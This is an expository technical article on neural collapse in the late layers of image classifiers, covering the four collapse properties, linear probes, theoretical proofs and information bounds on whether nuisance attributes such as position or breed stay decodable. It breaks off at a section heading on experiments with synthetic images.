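# Neural collapse and the loss of task-irrelevant attributes in the late layers of classifiers

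## Late layers, attributes, probes and neural collapse

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layers of a neural network classifier that has been trained for long enough. The network's internal representations of all the inputs in one class become nearly identical, and the classes end up equally far from one another, as far apart as the geometry allows. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured this pattern in image classifiers and named it in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

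A photograph of a dog shows the dog's breed, where it stood and how it was lit. If a classifier maps every dog photograph to almost the same point in its late layers, those layers may have lost this information entirely or may still hold faint traces of it. This section defines the terms needed to discuss the question and introduces the probe, a tool for measuring what information remains.

### A classifier of animals

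A network might sort photographs into three classes: cat, dog and horse. The photograph enters as a long list of pixel values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting list of activations is the photograph's feature vector at that layer. At the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, the feature vector often has between a few hundred and a few thousand entries.

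The final step is a linear classifier. For each class $c$ it has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$, and it computes the score $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$ from the penultimate feature vector $h$. The network predicts the class with the highest score. So the earlier layers must produce features that let a weighted sum separate cats from dogs.

Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct label. The loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training photograph correctly, because the probabilities of the correct labels can still move closer to 1. This period is called the terminal phase of training, and neural collapse occurs mostly during it.

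Species is the target attribute here, the property that the labels record. Position and lighting are nuisance attributes, which vary within a class and which the labels don't record. Breed is also a nuisance attribute, but it divides a class into subclasses, such as spaniel and greyhound within "dog". Which attributes count as nuisances depends on the labels, so if the same photographs were labeled by lighting, species would be a nuisance attribute.

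A feature vector is invariant to position if it does not change when the dog moves from left to right. A network can also classify well without this invariance, by encoding position in directions of feature space that do not overlap those it uses for species, which is called factorization. In both cases position has no effect on the final classifier's scores, so the scores cannot be used to distinguish them.

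### Linear probes

Linear probes are the standard way to tell them apart. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points inside a network.

Suppose researchers want to know whether the penultimate layer of the animal classifier still encodes the animal's horizontal position. They freeze the trained network, run a few thousand photographs through it, and store each feature vector with the animal's annotated position. On part of this data, they fit a linear classifier to predict "left half" or "right half" from the feature vector, or a linear regression to predict the coordinate itself. They then test the fitted probe on held-out photographs and measure its accuracy. With a softmax output and cross-entropy loss, fitting the probe is a convex problem, as Alain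 and Bengio point out, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

A probe's score has to be compared with chance. If animals stand left and right equally often, chance is 50%. If 70% of the dogs are labradors, a breed probe that always predicts "labrador" scores 70%. Attributes can also correlate with class. If most of the horses stood in daylight and most of the cats indoors, a probe could predict lighting quite well from species alone, even in a network that had kept no other information. A fair test of a nuisance attribute therefore balances the attribute across classes or fits the probe within one class. An attribute is decodable from a layer when a stated kind of probe predicts it better than chance on new inputs.

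Alain and Bengio used their probes to predict the target attribute, class. In a ResNet-50, an image network, already trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, the probes' error on validation images fell through nearly all the layers, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last.

A linear probe can improve with depth even though a later layer can never hold more information about the photograph than an earlier one. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, which states that if $X \to Y \to Z$ is a chain in which each step depends only on the one before it, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The probe measures how well a weighted sum can recover an attribute, and this can improve while information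 falls. When a linear probe for a nuisance attribute such as position fails, the layer may have lost that information, or may still hold it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

A probe can also succeed on an attribute that training did nothing to make decodable, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful comparison. Alain and Bengio placed probes on an untrained network using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and its random layers still cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Probes can also overfit when a layer has too many activations for the number of examples. Some layers of Inception v3, another network in the study, have more than 400,000 activations, and the probes there used a random 1,000 of them.

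Alain and Bengio noted that probes could be fitted at any layer to predict any factor, not just the class label. Most of the evidence on position, pose or breed comes from probes used this way.

### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues split neural collapse into four properties, NC1 to NC4. Write $C$ for the number of classes, $N$ for the number of training inputs in each, and $h_{i,c}$ for the penultimate feature vector of the $i$-th input in class $c$. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the mean over everything, and $\dot M$ the matrix whose columns are the centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$. Two covariance matrices describe the spread within classes and the spread between them:

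$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{CN}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C}\,\dot M\dot M^\top .$$

**NC1, variability collapse.** The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean, so that $\Sigma_W \to 0$. The usual measure is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix and $\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is non-zero and returns zero in the others. Papyan and colleagues describe the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with the spread between classes as signal and the spread within them as noise. Lower values mean more collapse. Doubling every feature vector leaves the value unchanged.

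**NC2, the simplex ETF.** After subtraction of $\mu_G$, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, and the angles are the largest that equality permits. The name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. In terms of the cosine between any two centred class means,

$$\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}\qquad (c\neq c').$$

To prove the bound, suppose $C$ vectors of length 1 have the same cosine $a$ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)a$, which can't be negative, so $a \ge -1/(C-1)$.

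For cat, dog and horse the cosine is $-1/2$, which is an angle of 120 degrees. One can check it from the general formula that Papyan and colleagues give, in which the class means are the columns of

$$M^\star = \sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}\left(I - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

With $C=3$ the first two columns are $\sqrt{3/2}\,(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ and $\sqrt{3/2}\,(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$. Each has length 1, and their inner product is $\tfrac32(-\tfrac29-\tfrac29+\tfrac19) = -\tfrac12$. The three columns add up to zero, so they lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. With four classes, the columns point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle between any two columns is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is barely more than 90 degrees.

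The three-armed wheel also helps in interpreting the size of NC1. Let the centred class means have length $r$, and let the features of each class scatter around their mean with standard deviation $s$ in both directions of the plane. Then $\Sigma_B$ is $r^2/2$ times the identity in that plane, and NC1 is $\tfrac{4}{3}(s/r)^2$. This is about 0.013 when $s$ is a tenth of $r$, and about 0.00013 when $s$ is a hundredth of $r$. Because NC1 is proportional to the square of $s/r$, the clusters become only ten times narrower relative to $r$ when NC1 falls by a factor of a hundred.

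The formula can miss nuisance attributes because $\Sigma_B$ is non-zero in at most $C-1$ directions, the ones that separate the class means, and the pseudo-inverse discards the rest. In a three-class network with 512 activations in its penultimate layer, the formula counts variation in two directions and ignores the other 510. If the network encoded position entirely at right angles to the plane of the class means, NC1 could be zero while position remained perfectly decodable. The stricter condition $\Sigma_W \to 0$ would rule this out, but researchers usually plot the ratio.

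**NC3, self-duality.** The weight vectors of the final classifier line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale. If $W$ is the matrix with rows $w_c$ and $\dot M$ is again the matrix of centred class means, then

$$\left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{\dot M}{\lVert \dot M\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F \to 0,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The vector that scores "dog" comes to point at the average dog.

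**NC4, the nearest class mean.** The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class whose training mean lies closest:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \langle w_c,h\rangle+b_c \ \to\ \arg\min_{c}\ \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert_2 .$$

Kothapalli (2022) reviews the theory in *Neural Collapse*, measuring each of the four properties with a number of this kind and counting a network as collapsed when all four numbers go to zero.

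The four are less independent than the list suggests. Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, then NC3 and NC4 follow, provided the final classifier is the best one for its features under squared error, or the one with the widest margin between classes (the limit of gradient descent on cross-entropy when the features stay fixed). The last step of the argument is easy to follow. Expand the squared distance from $h$ to a class mean:

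$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\langle h-\mu_G,\ \mu_c-\mu_G\rangle + \lVert \mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the third. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product, which the classifier computes under NC3. The four properties are thus not independent, and a network that shows all of them provides perhaps two pieces of evidence. Of these, NC1 is the one that matters for whether the features retain position or breed.

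The same paper gives a reason why the simplex should appear. It treats each class mean as a code word of length at most 1, which reaches a receiver with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added in every direction. As the noise shrinks, the chance of confusing two classes falls roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, and the largest possible $\beta$ is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{C}{C-1}$, which only a simplex ETF attains. (For three classes the means lie $\sqrt3$ apart, an error needs noise of at least half that distance, and $(\sqrt3/2)^2/2 = 3/8$ agrees with the formula.) The derivation assumes that all variation within a class is structureless noise, so it explains where the class means go but not whether the scatter around them encodes anything.

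### The measurements of 2020

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard labelled image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet). They gave every class in a dataset the same number of examples, cutting ImageNet to 600 images per class, and did not use data augmentation (randomly cropping or flipping training images). They trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, well past the point where most users would stop. For each combination of family and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the best final test error, so the published curves describe 21 selected networks.

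They passed the training images through each network at intervals during training and computed the means and covariances of the penultimate features. They took the terminal phase to begin at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because a few wrong labels in these datasets can keep a network from reaching 100%. Across the networks, the class means became more equal in length, the cosines between them moved towards $-1/(C-1)$, and the classifier weights became more closely aligned with the class means. NC1 fell, and kept falling long after the terminal phase had begun. The share of test images on which the network disagreed with the nearest-mean rule, which they used to measure NC4, shrank towards zero.

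How far NC1 fell depended heavily on the task. The original paper plots the values on a logarithmic scale, and *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reads them as about $10^{-4}$ for MNIST, the easiest collection, and above 1 for ImageNet, the hardest. By the three-class arithmetic above, $10^{-4}$ corresponds to clusters about a hundredth as wide as their distance from the centre. An NC1 above 1 is hardly a collapse, although NC1 did fall on ImageNet, as it did on MNIST.

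Papyan and colleagues saw the pattern as a benefit. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the median gain in test accuracy was about 0.35 percentage points, and the networks also became harder to fool with small adversarial changes to the image. Three of the 21 networks lost accuracy over the same period, including two of the three ImageNet networks.

The study that introduced neural collapse is broad, but it did not set out to measure the loss of nuisance attributes and includes no probes for them. Its NC1 values also describe training images, whereas an attribute counts as decodable only if a probe can predict it on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, collapse on the training set did not carry over to test images.

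### Two readings of collapse

One interpretation of these results is that a collapsed layer holds only the class. In the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai, Wang and Ma (2026) write that the features of each class go to a single vector "whereas all other information of the class is suppressed". They connect this to the information bottleneck, the hypothesis that a network learns a feature vector $z$ that contains as much information as possible about the label $y$ and as little as possible about the input $x$, by maximising $I(z;y)-\beta I(x;z)$ for some positive weight $\beta$. They argue that a classifier trained with cross-entropy in effect assigns one code word to each class, and that the information needed to segment, complete or generate an image is "severely lost". If so, the accuracy of probes for position, lighting and breed on the animal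 classifier's penultimate layer should drop towards chance as NC1 falls.

The textbook's illustration comes from the 2020 paper and shows the features of three CIFAR10 classes contracting onto three points. Papyan and colleagues drew it by projecting the features into three dimensions using a decomposition of the class means. A factorized network would keep information about position in directions orthogonal to the class means, and such a picture would not show variation in those directions.

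The other reading starts from the fact that NC1 approaches zero but does not reach it. A cluster can shrink to a hundredth of its former width and keep the same internal arrangement, with greyhounds on one side and spaniels on the other, and a probe can use large weights to magnify the differences. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, argue that the small remaining variation carries the structure of the inputs. On this view, falling NC1 means that variation from nuisance attributes is shrinking relative to the differences between classes, but it does not show whether a probe can still decode those attributes.

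*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* holds that inspection of feature layers, both in deep networks and in the inferior temporal cortex (a late stage of the primate visual system), does not support the idea that each class shrinks to a point. Even where NC1 does fall, another measure of within-class spread can rise. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained plain fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four standard image datasets. NC1 at the last hidden layer fell by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. Over the same training runs, a topological measure of within-class variability rose, with rank correlations between the two of about −0.9 on three datasets and −0.21 on the fourth. This is evidence against treating NC1 as a summary of everything that varies within a class. But a rise in spread is not yet evidence that the spread encodes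 position or breed, which can only be settled by probing for the attribute on inputs the network has not seen.

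## What theory predicts a probe can recover from collapsed features

When collapse is exact, a probe can recover only the class and whatever the class predicts. Real networks don't collapse completely, so whether a probe can recover a nuisance attribute depends on how fast its signal shrinks relative to the noise around it, which NC1 does not measure.

### Why training contracts each class

Most proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model. It drops all the layers below the penultimate one and treats the feature vectors of the training inputs as free variables, which the optimizer can place anywhere. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, justify this by the size of modern networks, which have enough weights to produce almost any features for their training inputs. With squared error, the task is to choose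 the features $h_i$ and the final classifier together so as to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Wh_i+b-y_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i\rVert^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of training inputs, and $y_i$ is the label vector, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The last two terms penalise large weights and large features. They stand in for weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every training step.

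The photographs appear nowhere in this formula. Two dog photographs have the same label, so the best feature vector for one is also the best for the other. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, turn this into a short proof. Take the $m$ feature vectors of one class and let $\bar h$ be their average. Squared length is a convex function, so

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert h_i\rVert^2\ \ge\ \lVert \bar h\rVert^2,$$

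with equality only if all the $h_i$ coincide. The squared error is also convex in $h$, so moving every feature vector to the average cannot raise it. The move does lower the penalty on the features, unless they coincided already. Every optimum therefore has zero variation within classes, however the labels are encoded as vectors. The same argument works for cross-entropy, which is convex in $h$ too.

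The penalty on the features is essential here. If $\lambda_H$ were zero, features of the same class could differ, without increasing the loss, in any direction that $W$ maps to zero, and those differences could still encode position.

The collapsed optimum is relevant only if training can reach it. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under cross-entropy with weight decay, the simplex ETFs are the model's only global minimisers. At every other point where the gradient vanishes, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. The loss therefore has no other local minima, and any method that can escape saddle points ends in a collapsed solution.

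### Proofs for trained networks

A model without photographs can't show whether a network that computes its features from photographs will collapse. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof of NC1 for deep networks trained end to end by gradient descent. It needs several assumptions:

- The network ends in at least two linear layers, with no nonlinearity between them.
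- The first layer has at least as many units as there are training inputs, and from the second layer on the widths never increase.
- The activation function is smooth, with a slope between some positive constant and 1. This excludes the ordinary ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, but allows smooth relatives of it.
- Training minimises squared error plus weight decay, in small steps, from suitable starting weights.

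Once the outputs nearly equal the labels, features of the same class can differ only in directions that the final weight matrix $W_L$ maps to zero. A factorized network would encode position in those directions. Weight decay prevents this by balancing the last two weight matrices, so that $W_L^\top W_L \approx W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$. The layer before the classifier then produces output only in directions that the classifier uses. Gradient steps on the loss leave the difference between these two products almost unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Fitting the labels takes time of order $\log(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and balancing takes time of order $1/\lambda$.

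Jacot and colleagues measure collapse by $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$. This ratio includes variation in every direction, unlike the usual NC1 formula, so a factorized attribute must also shrink when the ratio goes to zero.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, extended the theory to ResNets and transformers, in which each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose a chain of $L$ such blocks has to turn the number 1 into $e^a$. Each block can multiply by about $1+a/L$, and the total weight penalty is then about $L\,(a/L)^2=a^2/L$, which approaches zero as $L$ grows. A very deep network can thus move its features almost anywhere with almost no weight penalty, as in the unconstrained features model. The distance between the network's global optima and exact collapse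 shrinks roughly as $L^{-1/2}$.

This result covers only global optima and does not show that gradient descent finds them. If each block contains two linear layers, as is usual, the result also requires the weight penalty to weaken with depth. The theorem does not cover language-model pretraining, because the same context can have several correct continuations. In experiments on two image datasets and one film-review dataset, the collapse measures of trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks did improve with depth.

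Hong and Ling (2024) proved in *Beyond Unconstrained Features* that a network with a single hidden ReLU layer, however wide, cannot collapse unless the classes are linearly separable in the raw inputs. They also found that when the inputs are very noisy, the training features can collapse even though the network classifies new inputs badly, so proofs about training features don't establish what a probe will find on new inputs.

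### Why real features stop short

In practice NC1 levels off above zero. In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023) attribute this to the limited ability of a few layers to rearrange the features they receive. They tie the final features $H$ to the features $H_0$ of an earlier layer by adding a term proportional to $\beta\lVert H-H_0\rVert_F^2$ to the unconstrained features model. A large $\beta$ describes two neighbouring layers, and in this case they prove that the later layer has a lower ratio of within-class to between-class variation than the earlier one.

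Their formula for nearly collapsed features also shows what happens to a nuisance attribute. Let $\delta_0$ be the deviation of an input's earlier feature vector from its class mean, and $\delta$ the corresponding deviation one layer later. For deviations that average to zero within each class, the formula reduces to

$$\delta\approx\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\lambda_H/\lambda_W}\Big)\,\delta_0 \quad\text{along the classifier's weight vectors,}$$

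$$\delta\approx\Big(1-\tfrac{\lambda_H}{\beta}\Big)\,\delta_0 \quad\text{at right angles to them.}$$

With both penalties at 0.005, shrinkage at right angles to the weight vectors is 200 times weaker than shrinkage along them. An attribute encoded away from the class directions therefore fades much more slowly, at a rate set by the penalty on the features. This fits the slow second phase in the proof by Jacot and colleagues.

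Neither factor is zero, so this kind of layer shrinks the variation without erasing it. All deviations at right angles to the class directions also shrink by the same factor, so their arrangement stays intact. The approximation only holds for small deviations and neighbouring layers, and a deep nonlinear network could suppress some attributes more than others.

### Probes on exactly collapsed features

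Suppose now that collapse is exact. Every input of class $c$ has the same feature vector, and the centred class means, rescaled to length 1, are the vertices $m_1,\dots,m_C$ of a simplex ETF. A linear probe can then separate any group of classes from the rest. Choose a group $S$ of $k$ classes and let the probe's weight vector be the sum of their means, $w=\sum_{c\in S}m_c$. Since any two means have the cosine $-1/(C-1)$,

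$$\langle w,m_c\rangle=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C-k}{C-1} & \text{if } c \text{ is in } S,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{k}{C-1} & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

The score is positive for classes in the group and negative for the rest. For cat, dog and horse, a probe for "kept indoors" with $S$ = {cat, dog} gives cats and dogs a score of ½ and horses −1. Some arrangements of class means don't allow this separation. If four class means sat at the corners of a square, no straight line could separate one diagonal pair from the other.

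Numerical attributes work the same way. Let $f(c)$ be any number attached to a class, such as the average body weight of the species. A linear probe with weight vector $\frac{C-1}{C}\sum_c f(c)\,m_c$ and bias equal to the average of $f$ over the classes outputs exactly $f(c)$ for every class. A probe can therefore score perfectly on any attribute that is a function of the class, even a random grouping of the classes, so its success is not evidence that training organised the features around that attribute.

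The class means are also equally far apart, so clustering them cannot show which species are alike. Cats, for example, are exactly as far from dogs as from horses. A probe can still learn a grouping, because its training labels supply one, but it will not extend that grouping to a class missing from its training data. If researchers fit the "kept indoors" probe on cats and horses alone, its natural weight vector is $m_{\text{cat}}-m_{\text{horse}}$, and dogs get a score of $-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=0$, which is on the boundary.

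Exact collapse removes all information about how attributes vary within a class. Every dog image has the same feature vector, so any probe, linear or not, gives the same answer for all of them. If half the dogs are on the left and half are on the right, a probe for position is 50% accurate on them. The reading of Buchanan and colleagues is therefore right for exact collapse.

A probe can seem to recover a lost attribute if that attribute correlates with the class. Suppose the three species are equally common and daylight appears in 90% of the horse photographs, 50% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. The best guess from species alone is "daylight" for horses, "indoors" for cats and either one for dogs. This is correct in $(90+50+80)/3\approx 73\%$ of cases, compared with 53% for always guessing "daylight". A linear probe on fully collapsed features can reach 73% because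 the best guess is a function of the class, but it would do no better than chance on the dog photographs alone.

### A worked example of partial collapse

If the clusters have any width at all, these losses no longer follow. A two-dimensional example shows what decides the matter.

In a two-dimensional example, two class means lie at $+1$ and $-1$ on the first axis. A binary nuisance attribute, such as whether the animal stands left or right, shifts the features by $+a$ or $-a$ on the second axis. Both positions are equally common in each class. Both axes also have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$.

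The best probe for position within a class uses the sign of the second coordinate. It is correct whenever the noise doesn't push that coordinate across zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(a/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $a=0.5$ and $s=0.25$, the accuracy is $\Phi(2)\approx 97.7\%$.

If training shrinks both $a$ and $s$ a hundredfold, NC1 falls by a factor of 10,000, because it is proportional to the square of the widths. The probe's accuracy stays at 97.7%, because $a/s$ has not changed. However, the probe's weight must be a hundred times larger to give scores of the same size, so a researcher who penalises large weights could miss the attribute.

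| Features | $a$ | $s$ | Noise added afterwards | NC1 | $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before collapse | 0.5 | 0.25 | none | 0.031 | 0.375 | 97.7% |
| Everything shrinks 100-fold | 0.005 | 0.0025 | none | 0.0000031 | 0.0000375 | 97.7% |
| Same, with fixed noise | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0000031 | 0.0000375 | 54% |
| Attribute shrinks 10-fold more | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | none | 0.0000031 | 0.0000128 | 58% |

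(Both collapse measures describe the features before anyone adds noise.)

The third row shows how shrinkage can still reduce accuracy. Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.05 would hardly have affected the original features, but it is ten times larger than the shrunken shift, so accuracy drops to 54%. A trained network normally computes identical features every time for the same photograph, so the noise would have to come from something else, such as coarse rounding of the stored activations or noise added deliberately during use.

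In the last row, the attribute shrinks ten times more than the noise around it, and accuracy falls to 58% even with no added noise. NC1 is the same as in the second row because position lies at right angles to the class means, so two networks with the same NC1 can differ greatly in whether a probe recovers position. The ratio of traces falls only about threefold, which is easy to miss on a logarithmic plot that covers four orders of magnitude.

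Theory doesn't establish which of these rows describes a real network. The analysis by Tirer and colleagues supports the second, since variation from position and variation from noise shrink by the same factor in their model. Yang and colleagues proved that subclass structure can survive in a simplified network trained on synthetic Gaussian clusters. Training on class labels neither singles out position for removal nor encourages a layer to keep it, and in a nonlinear network the two kinds of variation need not shrink together.

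### Measuring information without noise

Mutual information makes no assumption about the type of probe, which might make it a better measure than probe accuracy, but its use led to a long dispute. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that during training the features first gain information about the label, then lose information about the input. They called the second phase compression and credited it with better generalization. Their networks used tanh, an activation function that saturates at −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU units and found no compression phase, as *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) recounts. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes the reply that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

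Part of the trouble is that the mutual information between inputs and features is uninformative for ordinary networks, which compute features as a fixed function of the input, without noise. If inputs vary continuously, the features generally determine at least some aspect of them to unlimited precision, so the mutual information is infinite. If there are only 1,000 possible inputs, all equally likely, it equals $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats (about 10 bits) as long as no two inputs have exactly the same features. Clusters can shrink by a factor of a million without changing either value.

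The curves in these papers moved because both groups had mostly sorted the activations into bins before computing anything. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned estimate measures clustering. For the second row of the table, with bins of width 0.1 centred on zero, dogs on the left and dogs on the right fall into the same bin. The estimate therefore counts position as lost, although a probe on the unbinned features is correct 97.7% of the time.

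Goldfeld and colleagues proposed studying networks with noise in their hidden layers, where the mutual information is finite and changes during training. In their experiments, the mutual information fell when the representations of same-class inputs moved closer together. They also reported evidence that compression may not cause generalization. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a wider mismatch between information bottleneck theory and the common use of noiseless networks. A claim that information about a nuisance attribute was lost therefore needs a stated resolution, such as a bin width or a noise level.

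### A bound on what survives added noise

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect this kind of information to neural collapse. They rescale the features so that the longest feature vector has length 1, and write $\tilde g(X)$ for the rescaled features of input $X$. Then they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction to obtain $Z$. With $Y$ for the class, their bound is

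$$I(Z;X\mid Y)\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \tilde g(X)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde g(X)\mid Y]\big\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the information that the noisy features carry about the input beyond its class. The expectation on the right is the within-class variance over all possible inputs, not just the training set.

To prove this, we write the information on the left as the entropy of $Z$ within a class minus the entropy of the noise. The Gaussian has the largest entropy among all distributions with a given covariance, so this difference is at most $\tfrac12\log\det(I+\Sigma/\sigma^2)$ for a class with covariance $\Sigma$. The result follows by applying $\log\det(I+A)\le\mathrm{Tr}(A)$, which holds for any covariance matrix $A$, and averaging over the classes.

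In the third row of the table, the within-class variance is $a^2+2s^2=0.0000375$, the feature vectors have lengths very close to 1, and $\sigma=0.05$. The bound is $0.0000375/0.005=0.0075$ nats.

Sakamoto and Sato bound only information, but two standard inequalities turn their bound into a limit on how well any probe can perform. Let $A$ be a binary attribute of the input that is balanced within each class.

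1. The noisy features depend on $A$ only through the input. By the data processing inequality, $I(Z;A\mid Y)\le I(Z;X\mid Y)$.
2. Within a class, let $T$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of $Z$ for the two values of $A$, that is, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event. The best possible probe has accuracy $\tfrac12(1+T)$. Each distribution lies at distance $T/2$ from their equal mixture, and the information about $A$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the two distributions to that mixture. Pinsker's inequality says that such a divergence is at least twice the squared distance, so the information is at least $2(T/2)^2=T^2/2$.

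Together they give

$$\text{accuracy}\ \le\ \tfrac12+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Z;X\mid Y)} .$$

The limit also holds for the average accuracy over several classes, because the square root is concave. For 0.0075 nats, the limit is about 56%, slightly above the 54% that the best probe achieves in the example. The limit also applies to nonlinear probes.

With less noise, the bound quickly becomes useless. Once the variance within classes reaches $\sigma^2$, the information bound reaches half a nat and the limit on accuracy reaches 100%. With $\sigma=0.001$ in the same example, the bound is almost 19 nats, although a binary attribute can supply at most 0.69, and the best probe is correct about 97% of the time. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity for any features that have not collapsed exactly. The bound therefore supports the claim that collapse hides nuisance attributes from anything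 that reads the features at limited precision, but it gives no reason to expect a probe on the exact activations to fail.

### Time scales and the MNIST experiments

Sakamoto and Sato also worked out when the contraction should happen. Under assumptions like those of Jacot and colleagues, with step size $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, fitting the training labels takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps and collapse takes on the order of $1/(\lambda\eta)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $\lambda=0.01$, collapse takes about a hundred times as long as fitting the labels, so a network may still have wide clusters if training stops soon after it fits them. These times come from upper bounds, so a network can also collapse sooner.

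Another theorem in the paper bounds the gap between the variance on training inputs and on new ones. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training inputs in a class, but the factors in front are large. For the MNIST digits, with 784 pixels and about 100 training images per class, the main term is at least $0.1\times\ln 100\times\sqrt{\ln 784}\approx 1.2$ even with its constants left out. The rescaled variance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this scale, and the evidence for contraction on new inputs comes from experiments.

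In the main experiments, Sakamoto and Sato trained a fully connected four-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images for 300,000 steps. They multiplied the initial weights by eight, which is known to produce grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training set. Within-class feature variance on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, well after the fit. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. At weight decay 0.01 and step 100,000, the network classified all the training images and 88% of the test images correctly, and the features of test images of the same digit had also moved closer together.

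The long delay did not appear in every architecture. In a convolutional network on the same digits, the features had already contracted when training accuracy first reached 100%. In a small vision transformer, the rescaled variance did not track test accuracy, although the ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell as accuracy improved.

Sakamoto and Sato then found that their estimate of the information about the input beyond its class fell along with the variance. A ResNet18 trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images showed a similar trend late in training. Some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, so the trend is more trustworthy than the values.

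The method has a more serious weakness for nuisance attributes. Sakamoto and Sato reduced the features to their four principal components, the directions of greatest variance, before estimating the information. Once ten classes have contracted, the directions of greatest variance are the nine spanned by the class means. The four components therefore come from those nine, and the estimate leaves out nearly everything orthogonal to them. In a penultimate layer of 200 units, the slant or thickness of a digit could remain in the other 191 directions.

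As a check, Sakamoto and Sato used a kernel-based measure of dependence that keeps all 200 directions, and it also fell. But its formula includes a small constant that stabilises a matrix inverse, and this constant suppresses the contribution of very faint variation. Both estimates can therefore fall while a linear probe on the exact activations still recovers the slant. Sakamoto and Sato did not fit such a probe.

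## Experiments on synthetic images with known attributes

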